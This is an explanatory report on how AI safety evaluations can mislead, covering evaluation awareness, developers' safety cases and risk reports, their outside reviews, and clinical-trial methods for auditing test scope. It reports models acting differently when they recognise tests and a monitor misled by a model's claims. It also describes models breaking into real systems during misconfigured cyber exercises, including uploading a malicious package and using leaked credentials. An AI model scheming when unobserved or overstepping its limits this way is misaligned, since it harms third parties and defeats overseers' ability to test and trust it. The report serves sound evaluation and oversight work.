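A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a safety result only if it changes the model's behaviour. The most direct evidence comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception (Schoen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers edited a model's written reasoning and counted covert actions, in which the model hides what it is doing. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed thoughts about being tested and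 less common when they inserted them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also cites this result.

Schoen and colleagues trained a model to scheme less, and it performed better on tests of covert action afterwards. But the training also made it more aware of its situation. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that at least part of the improvement depended on the model recognising the test. Removing the model's thoughts about being tested does not reproduce ordinary use, which differs from a test in many other ways.

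*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports experiments that changed the prompts given to open models. Some prompts referred to grading or to whether the situation was real. The largest reductions in compliance were 5 to 6 percentage points, while calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance. The results depended on the cue and on the judge that scored the answers. The researchers also found that detecting a test became much harder once they separated a prompt's format from its context. Some apparent awareness of tests may therefore be sensitivity to exam-style formatting.

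These comparisons need a second condition that the model treats as real use, which is hard to create. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers told models in the system prompt that they were talking to real users. The models often still indicated that they were being evaluated, apparently because of the style of the prompts. Leaving the system prompt empty did not help. If a model treats both conditions as tests, an experiment may find no difference between them even if the model behaves differently with real users.

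### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues give a name to the quantity that such experiments try to measure. The Evaluation Differential, or ED, is the difference between two averages for the same model and the same tasks:

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is the rate of a behaviour in contexts that look like tests, and P_D is its rate in contexts that look like ordinary use. If the behaviour is harmful, a negative ED means that the model does it more often in contexts that look like ordinary use. The scoring rule must be the same in both contexts, or the difference could come from the scoring, as it might in Gringras's comparison of answer formats. Each behaviour has its own ED, so a model could have a large ED for deception and an ED of zero for social bias.

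The definition does not require the model to know it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the 24-point gap in sycophancy, which comes from how users phrase their messages.

They prove that a single averaged score cannot reveal the ED. Suppose half of an evaluation looks like a test and half looks like ordinary use. In their proof, one model shows the behaviour every time in the first half and never in the second. Another shows it half the time in both. Both have an average of 50%, but the ED is 100 points for the first model and zero for the second. The same is true of less extreme rates:

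| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate in test-like contexts | 5% | 1% |
| Harm rate in ordinary contexts | 5% | 9% |
| Average of the two | 5% | 5% |
| ED | 0 points | −8 points |

The proof is simple because one number cannot determine two unknown rates, but it assumes that the evaluation includes both kinds of context. An ordinary benchmark may include only test-like contexts, in which case it measures P_T and provides no data on P_D.

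This is a failure of overlap, so a reviewer cannot fix the result by reweighting it, even if the test's languages and topics closely match those of real users.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the danger with invented numbers. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is no higher than 10%. Suppose other evidence suggests that being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, so the ED is −20. The rate in use is then

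P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

The test rate of 5% seems to satisfy the 10% limit, but the rate in use is 25%, which exceeds the limit by 15 points. The 25% comes entirely from the assumed ED, and nobody has measured such a rate. The claim that the model stays within the limit would fail with any ED below −5 points. References to grading or reality lowered compliance in open models by up to 5 to 6 points. An effect of 6 points on scheming would put the rate in use at 11%.

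Some conclusions from a test still hold when the ED is large. If a model schemed during a test, it is capable of scheming in those conditions. If the test was designed to provoke scheming and there is evidence that it did so more than ordinary use would, the test rate can serve as an upper limit on the rate in ordinary use. The test gives weaker support for an estimate of how often the model schemes in ordinary use, and a claim that this rate is below a limit may be wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit procedure, TRACE, for restricting claims in this way. TRACE cannot estimate an ED for a task that exists only as a test, such as a competitive benchmark, because the task has no ordinary-use version to compare.

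### Benchmark prompts and ordinary traffic

The prompts in a benchmark may differ from what people type. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public set of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity first by shared words, giving rare words more weight, and then by meaning, using a language model. On both measures, the benchmark prompts were a little over three times as similar to one another (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real queries (0.057 and 0.055).

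The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as they differed from ordinary traffic, so good results on both would be weak evidence about the whole range of real use.

Some of this distance is inevitable, because benchmarks of harmful requests rightly leave out the recipes, homework and spreadsheets that fill ordinary traffic. Kaur cautions that the real queries represent ordinary rather than malicious use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to test this, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks. The comparison also covers only the prompts, not whether any model fails more often on one set than on the other.

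Kaur, the paper's only author, works for the research arm of APIsec, a security company that may have a commercial interest in more demanding security tests. The benchmarks and conversations are public, so other researchers can check the comparison.

### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur also calculates how much a reader can learn when a model gives no harmful answers in a test. If a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 0.57% at 95% confidence. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would have a 59.4% chance of passing them all, yet it would give about 1,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests.

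The last column of the table below gives the probability, after a clean result, that the failure rate is the one shown rather than half of it, for a reader who initially thought the two equally likely.

| Failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% | Probability of this rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 44% |
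| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 50% |

For a harm that might occur once in a hundred prompts, a test that finds no failures provides strong evidence. Kaur calculates that this result would be 1.4 times as informative as finding exactly one failure. If the harm occurs once in ten thousand prompts or less, the same result provides almost no new information. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless, and wants developers to state which failure rates their tests could have detected.

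The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. Benchmark writers often produce several versions of one request, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide only about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

Even a large sample of real traffic can miss rare harms. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

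A skilled red team can provide much stronger evidence than random prompts. In an example by Kaur with invented rates, a team's full attempt to get harmful help from a model succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, a reader who thought the model was 50% likely to be dangerous should lower that probability to 10%. It would take roughly 4,400 clean answers to random prompts to provide that much evidence about a 0.1% failure rate. But if the team would also have succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the probability only to 40%. A high success rate against dangerous models is therefore not enough to make the team's failure informative.

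All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in the test and in use. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) show why this assumption matters with a theoretical example in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. A company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is malicious, and it runs 1,000 tests. If a malicious assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time in any setting, passing every test reduces the odds that the assistant is malicious to less than one in 20,000. But if a malicious assistant can tell tests from real work and writes secure code in every test, the probability stays at 50%, however many tests of this kind the assistant passes.

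## Reviews of developers' safety documents

People outside an AI company usually learn about its tests only from its system cards, risk reports and safety cases. Some reviewers now check these documents by comparing their claims with the tests behind them. One detailed review covers Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

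### DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In its May 2025 safety case, DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind then used tests on stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

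*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people examined this argument for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. They used a method for reviewing safety arguments that Bloomfield had helped develop. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

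Many of the problems the reviewers found concern scope. In a diagram of its argument, DeepMind claimed that the models could not cause severe harm even if they were misaligned. The text mostly refers to severe harm through scheming, which it says the models are "almost certainly incapable" of causing. Someone who saw only the diagram might think that DeepMind had also ruled out severe harm from misuse or ordinary mistakes. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the models were scheming. The broader claim depends on that assumption, because the tests covered only stealth and situational awareness.

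DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In other work, it had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity and had left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers argued that nobody can check a safety claim without knowing how much harm it covers. They defined severe harm themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

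They also could not tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with memory, tools, filters and the software that lets it act as an agent. DeepMind limited the claim to "internal deployment" but did not specify which staff would use the model, for what work or under what supervision. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. A model that helps maintain those products could do damage in many more ways than one used only by a research group.

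DeepMind expected the safety case to hold for "immediate successors" within four months, but named no measurable change that would invalidate it sooner. The argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and DeepMind was probably working to strengthen some of them, because situational awareness and planning make a model more useful. The review appeared in April 2026, long after the four months had passed.

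DeepMind's argument assumes that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, so it needed to rule out only one of them. If a reader is 90% sure that Gemini lacks the necessary stealth and 90% sure that it lacks the necessary awareness, and those judgements are independent, the chance that it lacks at least one is 99%. But if the reader is only 70% sure that severe harm requires both, the chance that the whole argument works is about 69%, and better tests could raise it to at most 70%. The two judgements also may not be independent, because a model that deliberately underperformed could fail both sets of tests.

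The reviewers therefore looked for severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The damage from the CrowdStrike update is well above the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, though Knight Capital's loss is below it. Both incidents show that one bad change can get through ordinary checks and cause enormous damage, which weakens DeepMind's premise that a model would need exceptional stealth. Because both were accidents, they do not show that a saboteur would have escaped notice.

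Barrett and colleagues judged the tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini performed poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the dangerous abilities in deployment.

Barrett and colleagues also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly, designing thoughtful tests, releasing them for others to use and listing some of the argument's weaknesses. Few public safety arguments are as explicit. The reviewers thought the gaps reflected the state of the field and were not specific to DeepMind.

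How severe the reviewers' verdict is depends partly on the safety case's purpose. They judged it by the standard for a decision to deploy a system, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or meant it as research. A research paper still needs to define the harm and the system, but it doesn't need a full list of hazards or a calculation of the remaining risk.

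### Results before and after safeguards

A safety result can describe a model before or after its developer adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) checked which kind of result the leading companies had published. They work mainly at FAR.AI, a research organisation that wants companies to publish both kinds.

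Suppose that two chatbots, with their safeguards on, each give useful help with 0.5% of dangerous requests. The first never refuses but is not capable of helping with more. The second could help with 90% but refuses nearly all of them. An attacker who got around the refusals would get help with 90% of requests from the second chatbot, but still only 0.5% from the first. Reporting only the results with safeguards would make the two look equally safe, and reporting only the 90% figure would not show how often the public product helps with dangerous requests.

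Results without safeguards matter most when a company lets users download or retrain a model, because users can then remove its refusals. Bowen and colleagues found that Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place, although customers could retrain two versions of the model on data of their choice.

| Company and model | Published results without safeguards | Published results with safeguards |
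|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, for a "low-refusal" version | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (chemical and biological risks) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen | No | Basic figures |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Some companies did not describe their test conditions clearly. Anthropic did not define "low-refusal", so readers could not tell how often the model version it described that way still refused. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing requests, and refusals can be mistaken for inability. On chemical and biological weapons, Meta published one sentence reporting no meaningful benefit to malicious users, and did not identify the model version it had tested.

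Bowen and colleagues also tried out their approach on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then turned the questions into dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. FAR.AI's summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, gives approximate results:

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
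|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous when judged only on knowledge. A test of compliance alone would make o1 look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 showed far more chemistry knowledge and would be more worrying if its refusals failed. The researchers call this a demonstration, not a safety assessment. Making a weapon also takes much more than answering multiple-choice questions.

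These models are now obsolete, and companies have since published some comparisons with and without safeguards. For example, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could cut break-ins more than 100-fold. Anthropic has checked whether its safeguards would have stopped several real break-ins by its models. Both companies published these results after security incidents.

### Test awareness in a recent system card

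Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, examines whether the model treats a test as a test, a condition that the 2025 audit did not cover. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity during automated behaviour tests, and an AI judge scored the findings. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge scored the model as having treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%.

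*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, credits the company with seriously trying to measure test awareness but objects that the card barely estimates how much that awareness affects behavior. Readers learn that awareness influenced many choices, but not whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

The omission could matter a lot. Suppose 1% of transcripts contained a harmful act, both among those with signs of awareness and among those without. If the 43% with such signs provide no evidence about ordinary use, the earlier formula for untested cases gives a rate in use anywhere from 0.57% to 43.57%, though the upper end is very unlikely. Anthropic could help readers by reporting the rate of harmful acts separately for the two groups, although the groups may also differ in other ways.

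### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that catastrophic risk from its models is low. The first covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, and extended that judgement to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR saw an unredacted version of the next sabotage report, on Opus 4.6, and found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

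METR (2026) was more critical of another report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. Part of the report's evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", although a missing answer isn't evidence either way.

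METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed with the conclusion because evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields. When a document's argument is flawed, a reviewer needs outside evidence to tell whether its conclusion is true.

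The next full report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It lists the changes Anthropic had made to its thresholds for automated research and for weapons since the previous report. Without that list, a reader might compare statements in the two reports that a model is below a threshold as if the thresholds were the same.

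In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) finds it odd that Anthropic's main threat models leave out cyberattacks. He understands the argument that a cyberattack alone might not be catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with the risk in practice. Weeks earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic did not hide the omission, but a reader who takes "low catastrophic risk" to include cyberattacks is applying the conclusion outside the scope of Anthropic's report.

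METR's access varied between reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

METR had much more access for the section on automated research, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. Anthropic had released newer models by then, so the review was already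 partly historical.

Giving reviewers more access did not give the public much more evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had best informed METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know that important evidence exists, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

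An outside assessment can also depend heavily on what a developer chooses to supply. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, relying mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee, and background information on earlier models. It ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

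### Missing tests and motives

A blank in FAR.AI's table means that a company did not publish a result, though it may still have run the test. Barrett and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that if DeepMind had a fuller description of the system, the company had not included it in the paper. A company that never tested its model without safeguards could publish the same system card as one that ran the test and got an alarming result.

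The difference matters because, as in the two-city game, a published result is less reassuring if the developer is hiding another result that was no better. A reader could tell these cases apart from the company's test logs, but not from the system card alone.

Motive is even harder to establish. A company might withhold a result because it looks bad, because the details would help someone build a weapon or help competitors, or because nobody had time to write it up. Anthropic's miscounted survey answer made its case look slightly stronger, but a clerical mistake would explain the miscount as well as an attempt to mislead would. The reviews above show missing information, unclear descriptions and claims broader than the evidence, but none shows that a developer narrowed a test to get a better result.

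### A simulation connected to the internet

Document reviewers normally accept a developer's description of its test conditions. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that one of its own descriptions was wrong. In its cybersecurity exercises, a model had to break into a target machine and retrieve secret data. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected some of the exercises to the real internet.

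In July, Anthropic reported that a search of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had broken into real systems. While collecting records for METR, it found runs that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The same outside partner had built all the exercises involved.

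In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of the exercise's fictional target.

The real conditions in this case were wider than the declared ones, apparently by accident, and the outcome embarrassed the company, so this was not scope gaming. The exercises also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's released models, as is standard in such tests. The case matters for document reviews because a report on these exercises would have stated clearly that the models had no internet access, and only a search of the records showed that this was false.

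The number of incidents is a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way online. Incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but Anthropic chose the 141,006 because it thought the model could have had internet access, without confirming a connection in each. The rate among connected runs could be much higher. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in a separate cybersecurity test of Mythos 5, also without the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended limits in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate for that test could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. The tasks differed, so this rate cannot be applied to Anthropic's exercises.

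Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In its September assessment, it concluded that the models had misread or ignored strong evidence that the targets were real and had acted recklessly. Anthropic had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with added signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

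Anthropic's pre-release testing had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits, but it has now added one. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

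The company then tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on Claude Fable 5, its publicly released model at the time, would have blocked all three. The filters in its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model insisted that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to the same conclusion.

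### What the rules require about test conditions

The EU's AI Act addresses scope most directly in its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 9, a provider must assess the risks of using the system for its intended purpose and the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes use outside that purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. The Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, technical documents and advertising, so a company that advertises its product in Swahili cannot limit the purpose to English in the manual. Under Article 10, test data should also suit the places and settings in which the provider intends people to use the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

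General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside the high-risk category. The Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers must evaluate them, try to defeat their safeguards and document the results. The Act does not specify which languages, tools or types of user these tests must cover. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. When Bowen and colleagues wrote their audit, the code's second draft called for comparing a model's risks with and without safeguards, and the final version, from July 2025, kept that comparison.

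Several of the final code's other provisions also address the problems that reviewers found. Developers that sign it agree to:

- test with tools and supporting software like those in expected use, and match the skill of likely attackers in getting results from the model;
- report all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with the scoring method and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
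- state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing the model would no longer hold.

These reports go to the EU's AI Office. The code calls for public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks, so the office could learn of a test with unfavorable results that never appears in a system card.

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and would require a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. Separate reviews could prevent the confusion in DeepMind's case over what "internal deployment" covers, if each safety case specifies the users, tools and permissions at that stage. Outsiders can check this only if OpenAI publishes the safety cases or gives reviewers access to them.

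It is disputed whether EU law covers tests run before a model's release. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption excludes pre-release tests. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

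The exemption, in Article 2, covers research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic's exercises were pre-release tests, which supports the lawyers' reading, but their effect on real companies counts against it. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. That definition does not clearly cover Anthropic's case, because the company meant to run a simulation and ended up on the real internet by mistake.

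## How reviewers can detect a narrowed scope

A reviewer can look for a narrowed scope in six steps. Most of the evidence for these steps comes from medicine, where researchers have often compared trials with ordinary care.

| Step | Access needed | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the conditions tested, claimed and in use | Published documents | A claim wider than the test |
| 2. Account for every dropped case | Test logs | Failures removed after a run |
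| 3. Compare test coverage with usage records | Counts of use by condition | Conditions with no tests at all |
| 4. Compare event rates with an outside expectation | Test results and data from ordinary use | Test cases that are easier than real ones for unrecorded reasons |
| 5. Test the excluded conditions | The product as users get it | A higher harm rate outside the test |
| 6. Compare the final scope with a registered one | A dated plan | Conditions dropped after testing began |

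### Tested, claimed and actual conditions

The reviewer starts by writing the three sets of conditions next to each other. For the chatbot tested only in English, part of the table might look like this:

| Condition | Tested | Claimed | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English | No limit stated | 60% English, 40% other |
| Product | Developer's app, filters on | "The model" | The app, and other companies' products without the filters |
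| Length | One question, one answer | No limit stated | Often ten exchanges or more |
| Version | March | Current version | Updated in June |

If a claim states no limit, the reviewer should read it as having none, because most readers will. Every row in the table contains a mismatch, but the table can't show which mismatches affect the harm rate.

The wording in the "claimed" column should come from the summary or press release that most people will read. *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* (Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues, 2008) points out that some health workers have easy access only to a trial's abstract. In two reviews it cites, only 43% and 40% of abstracts gave the number of participants analysed.

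Where possible, reviewers should fill in the "tested" column from the test's own settings, because published descriptions can be incomplete. Published descriptions of clinical trials' eligibility criteria, for example, often leave things out.

A developer can make this step useless with a vague claim such as "Extensive testing found low risk," which contains no conditions to compare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a template sentence for more specific claims. Written for trials of how AI access affects people's performance, the template has blanks for the population and task, the AI system, the estimated effect, the comparison and the study period. It ends with a statement that wider use of the result requires more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit the template probably goes further than the study. Adapted to the chatbot, the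 sentence would be: "In single-exchange English conversations in the developer's app in March, 0.2% of answers were harmful; other uses require more evidence."

### Dropped cases

Many reports of clinical trials include a flow diagram showing how many people researchers assessed, randomised, treated, followed up and analysed. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the current reporting checklist, asks for the losses and exclusions after randomisation, with reasons. It does not accept "protocol deviation" as a sufficient reason for excluding someone. The report should describe the deviation, because people may drop out when the treatment harms them.

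A safety test can have the same kind of record. Suppose the chatbot's developer reports ten harmful answers to 9,900 prompts, or about 0.1%, and its logs show this:

| Stage | Prompts left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 14,000 | |
| Selected | 10,200 | 3,800 not in English |
| Run | 10,000 | 200 duplicates |
| Scored | 9,900 | 100 "ambiguous", of which 10 had produced harmful answers |

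Restoring the 100 ambiguous prompts doubles the English rate to 0.2% (20 of 10,000). The table also shows that the developer had 3,800 prompts in other languages and chose not to run them, which readers could not have learned from the system card.

*Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials* describes 14 reviews that collected the original patient records from 133 cancer trials. In 69% of the trials, the original analysis had left out between 0.3% and 38% of the randomised patients, often more from the group on the new treatment. The reviewers restored about 1,800 patients. Leaving them out would have favoured the new treatments, though usually only slightly. The largest concern was a review of chemotherapy for soft tissue sarcoma, where restoring patients moved the hazard ratio for death from 0.85 to 0.90 and weakened already borderline evidence of a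 benefit.

The reason for an exclusion may matter more than the number of exclusions. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* cites a study of trials with a "modified" analysis, in which researchers excluded some randomised participants by their own rules. These trials' odds ratios were on average 0.80 times those of trials that analysed everyone, so the treatments looked better. Another study found no clear exaggeration in trials that lost more than 20% of their participants. Each finding comes from a single study, but together they suggest that a reviewer should look most closely at test cases the developer chose to remove. Some of those removals will be reasonable, such as deleting a Danish prompt mislabelled as English.

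Reports of randomised trials often leave out how many people researchers excluded at entry, when the scope narrows. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* examined 236 diagrams and found that 98% gave the number of people randomised, but only 57% gave the number who had failed the entry criteria. A developer's table should therefore begin with the number of prompts the developer collected before excluding any.

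A developer could get around this step by trying out its prompts informally and starting the official log only after removing the ones that failed. Records of computing use may expose this if they show many more model runs than the log does.

### Test coverage and usage records

Next, the reviewer lists each condition in real use, its share of that use, and its number of test cases. Medical researchers make a similar comparison when they apply a trial's entry criteria to ordinary patients' records. A condition with users but no test cases violates overlap, the requirement that every condition in use also appears in the test, and reweighting the results cannot fix that. For the chatbot, 40% of use has no test cases, so based on the English result alone, the overall harm rate could be anywhere from 0.12% to 40.12%.

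The list should include combinations of conditions. A developer might test English with web access and French without it, which would cover both languages and both settings but leave French with web access untested.

A developer can game the comparison by supplying a flattering sample of its usage. It might leave out business customers, or choose a month before the product launched in India. If the sample showed only 10% of use in other languages, the chatbot's overall rate would appear to be 0.38% instead of 0.92%. If a regulator accepted no more than 0.5%, the chatbot would pass with the skewed sample but fail with an accurate one. A reviewer who knows the rates in both language groups doesn't need the exact share, because the chatbot exceeds the limit whenever other languages make up more than about 17% of use. App-store figures or a customer survey might be enough to establish that.

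Vishwarupe and colleagues consider who gets to define ordinary use the central governance problem for audits like these. If the developer alone defines it, the audit will have the same blind spots as the original test. They want outside auditors, or institutions that use the system, to be able to contest the definition, and recommend repeating the analysis with several plausible versions of it.

The reviewer needs only counts, not conversations, so privacy is less of an obstacle. Even counts can identify people if a language has only three users in some region, so the developer may have to merge small groups. Merging can also hide a group with no tests, so a reviewer with confidential access should see the original groups.

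### Event rates and an outside expectation

Two sets of cases can match on every recorded characteristic and still differ in difficulty. Medical researchers can detect this using serious adverse events, which include deaths, life-threatening events and hospital admissions. Trials must report these events whatever their cause, so a broken hip counts even in a trial of an asthma drug. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how frail the participants are. If they resemble ordinary patients, they should die or go into hospital about as often.

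Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events*, compared the observed and expected numbers of serious adverse events in 483 drug trials, which covered 21 medical conditions and 636,267 participants. They used the health records of 2.3 million people in Wales to estimate how often people with each condition died or had an urgent hospital admission, by age and sex. They then applied those rates to the ages and sexes of each trial's participants to get the expected number of events, and divided the observed number by the expected number.

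To take an invented example, suppose a trial follows 600 people in their sixties and 400 in their seventies for a year. If ordinary patients of those ages have 0.2 and 0.4 events a year, the trial should record

600 × 0.2 + 400 × 0.4 = 280 events

If it records 168, the ratio is 168/280, or 0.60. That was also the median ratio across the 21 conditions. The lowest was 0.27, for dementia. The ratio was below 1 for 18 conditions, and for 12 of those the 95% interval excluded 1.

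The gap has several possible explanations. Trial participants may get better care, sponsors may fail to report some events, and the trials took place in many countries while the comparison patients were all Welsh. The drugs explain little of it, because event rates were similar in treated and comparison groups. Hanlon and colleagues also used individual records from 125 trials to adjust for how many other illnesses each participant had. This moved most ratios closer to 1, but most remained below it. Diabetes trials that deliberately recruited high-risk patients, such as people with kidney disease, had some of the ratios closest to 1. This supports the explanation that most trials select healthier people.

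An earlier study of blood-pressure drugs, *Observed and expected serious adverse event rates in randomised clinical trials* (Hanlon, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021), found a larger gap. It compared 110 trials with 56,036 people in Wales who had started similar drugs. After adjustment for age and sex, ordinary patients had 4.2 times as many serious adverse events as participants in standard trials. Trials restricted to people aged 60 or over had more events than standard trials, but ordinary patients of the same ages had 4.8 times as many as the participants in those trials. Adding an underrepresented group to a test may therefore help less than expected if the test includes only the group's healthiest members. A developer that adds Swahili prompts could make the same mistake by using only short, polite ones.

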